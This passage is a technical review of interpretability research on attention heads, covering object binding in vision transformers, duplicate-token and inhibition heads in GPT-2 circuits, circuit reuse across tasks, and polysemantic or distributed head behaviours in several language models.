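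For the harder task, they trained linear probes to predict whether a pair was the same or different. Probe accuracy rose until around layer 5, then stayed level. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair in layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as different, whereas adding the direction for "same" had little effect. In later layers the intervention mostly failed, although the probe was still as accurate. The model had probably moved the result elsewhere by then, since almost all attention from the objects went to background patches after layer 6.

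The order of the attention patterns also seems to help a model learn. A model trained from scratch was right on 76.5% of test images in the simpler task. Rewarding it during training for attending first within objects and then between them raised this to 93.9%. In the harder task, the same reward left test accuracy at chance. Accuracy reached 94.1% only when the researchers also rewarded the model for keeping shape and color separate.

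### Patches of the same object

Before a model can compare two objects, it has to determine which patches belong to each. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found heads, mostly in the first four layers, that use continuous outlines to do this. These heads attend more to a neighbouring patch when a curve continues across the border than when the researchers have rotated that patch. Ablating the five most sensitive heads often made a probe for whether two patches belong to the same object worse on whole objects than on scrambled ones, as expected if the heads help join patches along an outline.

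Most such tests leave easier cues available, because patches of the same object tend to be close together and look alike. Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, removed these cues by comparing only patches from objects of one category, such as two zebras, and matching the distance and direction between them. They tested eight pretrained vision transformers using the heads' own vectors, without training a probe. The table gives the AUC on held-out images (chance is 0.5).

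| Model | Residual stream | Queries | Keys | Attention | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.636 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Supervised model | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.648 | 0.598 |

In all eight models, attention or the vectors that determine it separated the two objects better than the values did. In the heads that separated them best, the values identified the category better. Such a head can therefore attend differently for two zebras even though its values mainly indicate that both are zebras.

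Patches of the same object need not attend to one another. Sabri and colleagues found that they tend to attend to the same region of the image, whose average position they call the object's attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$. In one DINOv2 head, these two coordinates alone predicted whether two different body parts belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the residual stream. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address but barely changed the other's.

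To explain the addresses, they showed that the average key at each position varies smoothly across the image, so a query needs only five numbers to favour a region. When they replaced these numbers in the query of a patch on person A with those from a patch on person B, the head's attention shifted towards B. A random change of the same size to the query left the attention mostly on A. The new numbers predicted 82% of the variation in how far the address moved.

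This is direct evidence for how the head directs its attention, but the matching probably happens earlier. The query already specifies a region, so earlier layers must have computed the rough location of the patch's object. The edit also had a limited effect, since later heads that distinguish the two people still favoured person A.

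## Whether a head keeps its role outside the task in which it was found

Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does on one kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues found the duplicate token heads of GPT-2 Small using sentences about people giving things to each other. Such sentences make up a tiny share of ordinary text, and a head that detects repeated names in them may do something else in a recipe or a computer program. Kissane and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

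### Repeats of other words

If a duplicate token head detects duplicates, it should respond to any repeated word. Balogh tested this with ordinary content words and random tokens. General repeat detectors such as head 0.1 averaged 0.70 on an index of how well their response carried over from names, while the other duplicate token heads averaged 0.49. In 761 Wikipedia passages, the repeat detectors missed fewer than 1% of repeats. The label therefore applies to head 0.1 well beyond names. But removing these heads also affected how the model processed new tokens, so they probably do more than detect repeats.

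At a repeated word, head 3.0 puts an average of 28% of its attention on the first occurrence, about 51 times as much as it gives a random earlier position when nothing repeats. But in a second test, it also attended to earlier text from every new word, even when the context held only five different tokens. Balogh therefore reclassified it as a head that attends to earlier text in general.

This conclusion may be too strong. Balogh counted a false match whenever more than 0.1 of a head's attention went to earlier text, and the ordinary heads used for comparison also had a false-match rate of 100%. A head that attends to an early token by default when it finds no match would also fail this test.

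### From names to colors

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) checked whether a model also uses the heads from the name task in a task about colors. A typical prompt gives a solved example with other objects, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first confirmed that it solves the name task with the same kinds of heads as the smaller model.

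The prompts in both tasks repeat a word. In the color task, for example, duplicate token and induction heads at the second "pencil" attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it. In the name task, inhibition heads use this kind of match to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. In the color task, three "content gatherer" heads instead pass on which object the question is about, which helps the mover heads find the right color. The heads that detect repeats therefore keep their role, even though a repeat helps rule out a name in one task and helps identify the answer in the other.

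The researchers compared the most important 2% of heads at each step and found that the two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78%). The other seven were the content gatherers, the three inhibition heads and negative mover head 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The inhibition heads were active in the color task, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors.

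| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The researchers supplied the information about which colors were wrong, so 93.7% does not measure what the model can do without help. The more useful result is that the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit, so the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colors as well as names. The intervention did not test the duplicate detectors. The evidence for those comes from path patching, attention patterns and a test on repeated random tokens.

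The circuits for other tasks overlapped much less. In GPT-2 Medium, only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit were also in the name circuit, and all 3 were induction heads. A circuit for completing sentences such as "The capital of France is" had 16 components, and 4 of them were also in the name and color circuits. All 4 were mover heads, as one might expect, since the sentence contains no repeat to detect.

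The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover or negative mover heads in the color task, so a head can keep its function in a second task without being important there. The lists leave out heads that act through other heads, so they do not show whether larger models reuse their duplicate detectors.

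### When both names repeat

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the name circuit of GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". Both names repeat, so the circuit should fail if it simply discards repeated names. In a longer version, "Mary" occurs three times.

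Wang's group had tried similar prompts only on the full model, not on the circuit by itself. Nainani's group used 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

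The original circuit outperformed the model on the prompts where it should have failed because of how the researchers isolated it. They replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, and the circuit includes connections into the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". The replacement therefore removed most of the information that "Mary" also repeats, which let the circuit give the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their abbreviation for the second occurrence of the subject.

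The effect is visible in single heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Duplicate token head 3.0 also attends about equally to the two names in the full model and more to "John" in the circuit. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend similarly to both names in both settings, as expected, because they are in the first layer and the replacement doesn't change their input.

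The researchers then restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", which added 10 to the original 110 when the name occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. All 26 heads of the original circuit remained important, and a new search found no others with comparable effects. The duplicate detectors thus seem to do the same job on these prompts, but they now mark both names, which makes the model's prediction less certain. The extended circuits are still incomplete, since they recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original prompts.

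They also don't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first in the text, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model. But "John" is always the last name in these prompts, so they might favour either the most recent repeat or the subject of "gave". An ending such as "John, who had talked to Mary, gave a drink to" could separate these explanations.

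A model's weights can provide evidence that does not depend on any prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the directions that one head can write with those that a later head can read:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, so the overlap can range from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 Small. One of the highest overlaps is between the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 and the queries of name mover head 9.6, a connection that the name circuit requires. The connection therefore exists for any text, but the overlap does not show what information passes through it or how often.

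### Several behaviours in one head

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to revisit heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had found with narrow tasks. One was a line width head, which helps measure the length of a line before boundary heads compare it with the current character count. On a broad sample of text, it did three things:

- It attended from one line break to an earlier one, the behaviour that had given it its name.
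- It linked the parts of words that the tokenizer had split, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It linked the parts of years. Haiku reads 1776 as the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1".

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters, one for each behaviour. These clusters are only suggestive, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that determine attention. But most of the other examples they examined also fitted one of the three descriptions.

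Even a description that fits the examples can be wrong about the range of inputs a head responds to. QK attribution for the years paired a feature for "1" with one for the three digits after it, so the head seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit, and its cause is unknown.

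A second head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly contained such a question. In a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce it. The head then copied that content, much as an induction head does.

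This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The features involved differed from one example to the next, but the head's key matrix mapped the feature for "correct answer" and other features for relevant content to similar directions, even though the "correct answer" feature was nearly perpendicular to the others in the residual stream. For the line width head's years behaviour, the features closest to a years feature were all about years.

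Luger's group concluded that the line width head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated behaviours. Their best guess is that the answer selection head has one broad behaviour, whose rule may involve too many dimensions for a short description. They are not fully convinced, because they have examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "relevant content" fits so many situations that further examples of it would add little support.

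One head can have several behaviours that don't interfere. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when it links the parts of a year and (0, 1) when it links line breaks. Later components can read each number separately. An MLP neuron can write along only one direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later components need other neurons to tell them apart.

Anyone can now run similar checks on many other models, because the website Neuronpedia offers HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

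### Behaviours spread over several heads

A single head may also be too small a unit if several heads carry out one behaviour together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multi-token transcoders, networks that imitate an attention layer using many features. Each feature moves one kind of information, using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

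The researchers considered this moderate evidence that behaviours are spread across heads. But a mix of heads is more flexible than a single head, so some loss would be likely even if behaviours were not spread out. For example, some features subtract one attention pattern from another, which a single head cannot do. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head matches two items.

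In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement attention layers that learn their own queries and keys. Each replacement layer has about 6,000 small heads for Pythia-160M, compared with 12 in the original layer, and about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32. Each small head writes along one direction, and only 64 or 128 are active at each token.

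About 25% of the small heads corresponded to more than one original head. One small head that performs induction only for "you" drew almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. In Llama, the method found small heads that each carried partial information about a number. For the 36 in "36+62=", one responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and one to numbers ending in 6 to 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

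The method has serious limits as an explanation of matching. Groups of small heads share the same queries and keys, most small heads are never active, and the method leaves part of the original output unexplained. He et al. also failed to find small heads that work together through queries or keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. Luger et al. add that limiting each small head to one output direction splits a general behaviour such as copying into many pieces, with one for "you", another for last names and so on.

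Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights themselves. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple parts. They trained the parts so that any input needs only a few of them, and removing the others in any combination, even the most damaging one, should barely change the output. For head $h$, the attention score then becomes

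$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} (v_a\cdot x_i)\,\big(u_a^h\cdot R_{i-j}\,u_b^h\big)\,(v_b\cdot x_j)$$

Here, $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the directions that query part $a$ and key part $b$ read from the residual stream. All heads in the layer share these directions. The middle factor differs between heads and depends, through the rotation $R_{i-j}$, on the distance between the two positions. One pair of parts can therefore apply the same rule in several heads, but at different ranges.

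The researchers found such a pair, made up of a query part and a key part, for attending to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in every head of the layer that had attended strongly to recent tokens. The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, and this pairing produces short-range attention in some heads and long-range attention in others. The layer's main previous-token head takes part in both behaviours.

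Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key part for "it" and another mainly for "there", mostly within two heads. This matches two kinds of word, but only crudely, because "is" can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Single heads can still be useful units despite these results. Training rewards explanations with few parts, and one part can span all heads without extra penalty, so the method will tend to merge similar behaviour in different heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the heads involved in attending to recent tokens read mostly different information from those tokens, so they still differ in what they move.

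Luger's group set a stricter standard, under which a behaviour spread over heads should be hard to understand in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together. In May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They suggested starting with the line width head, by finding weights for three separate heads that each perform one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output.
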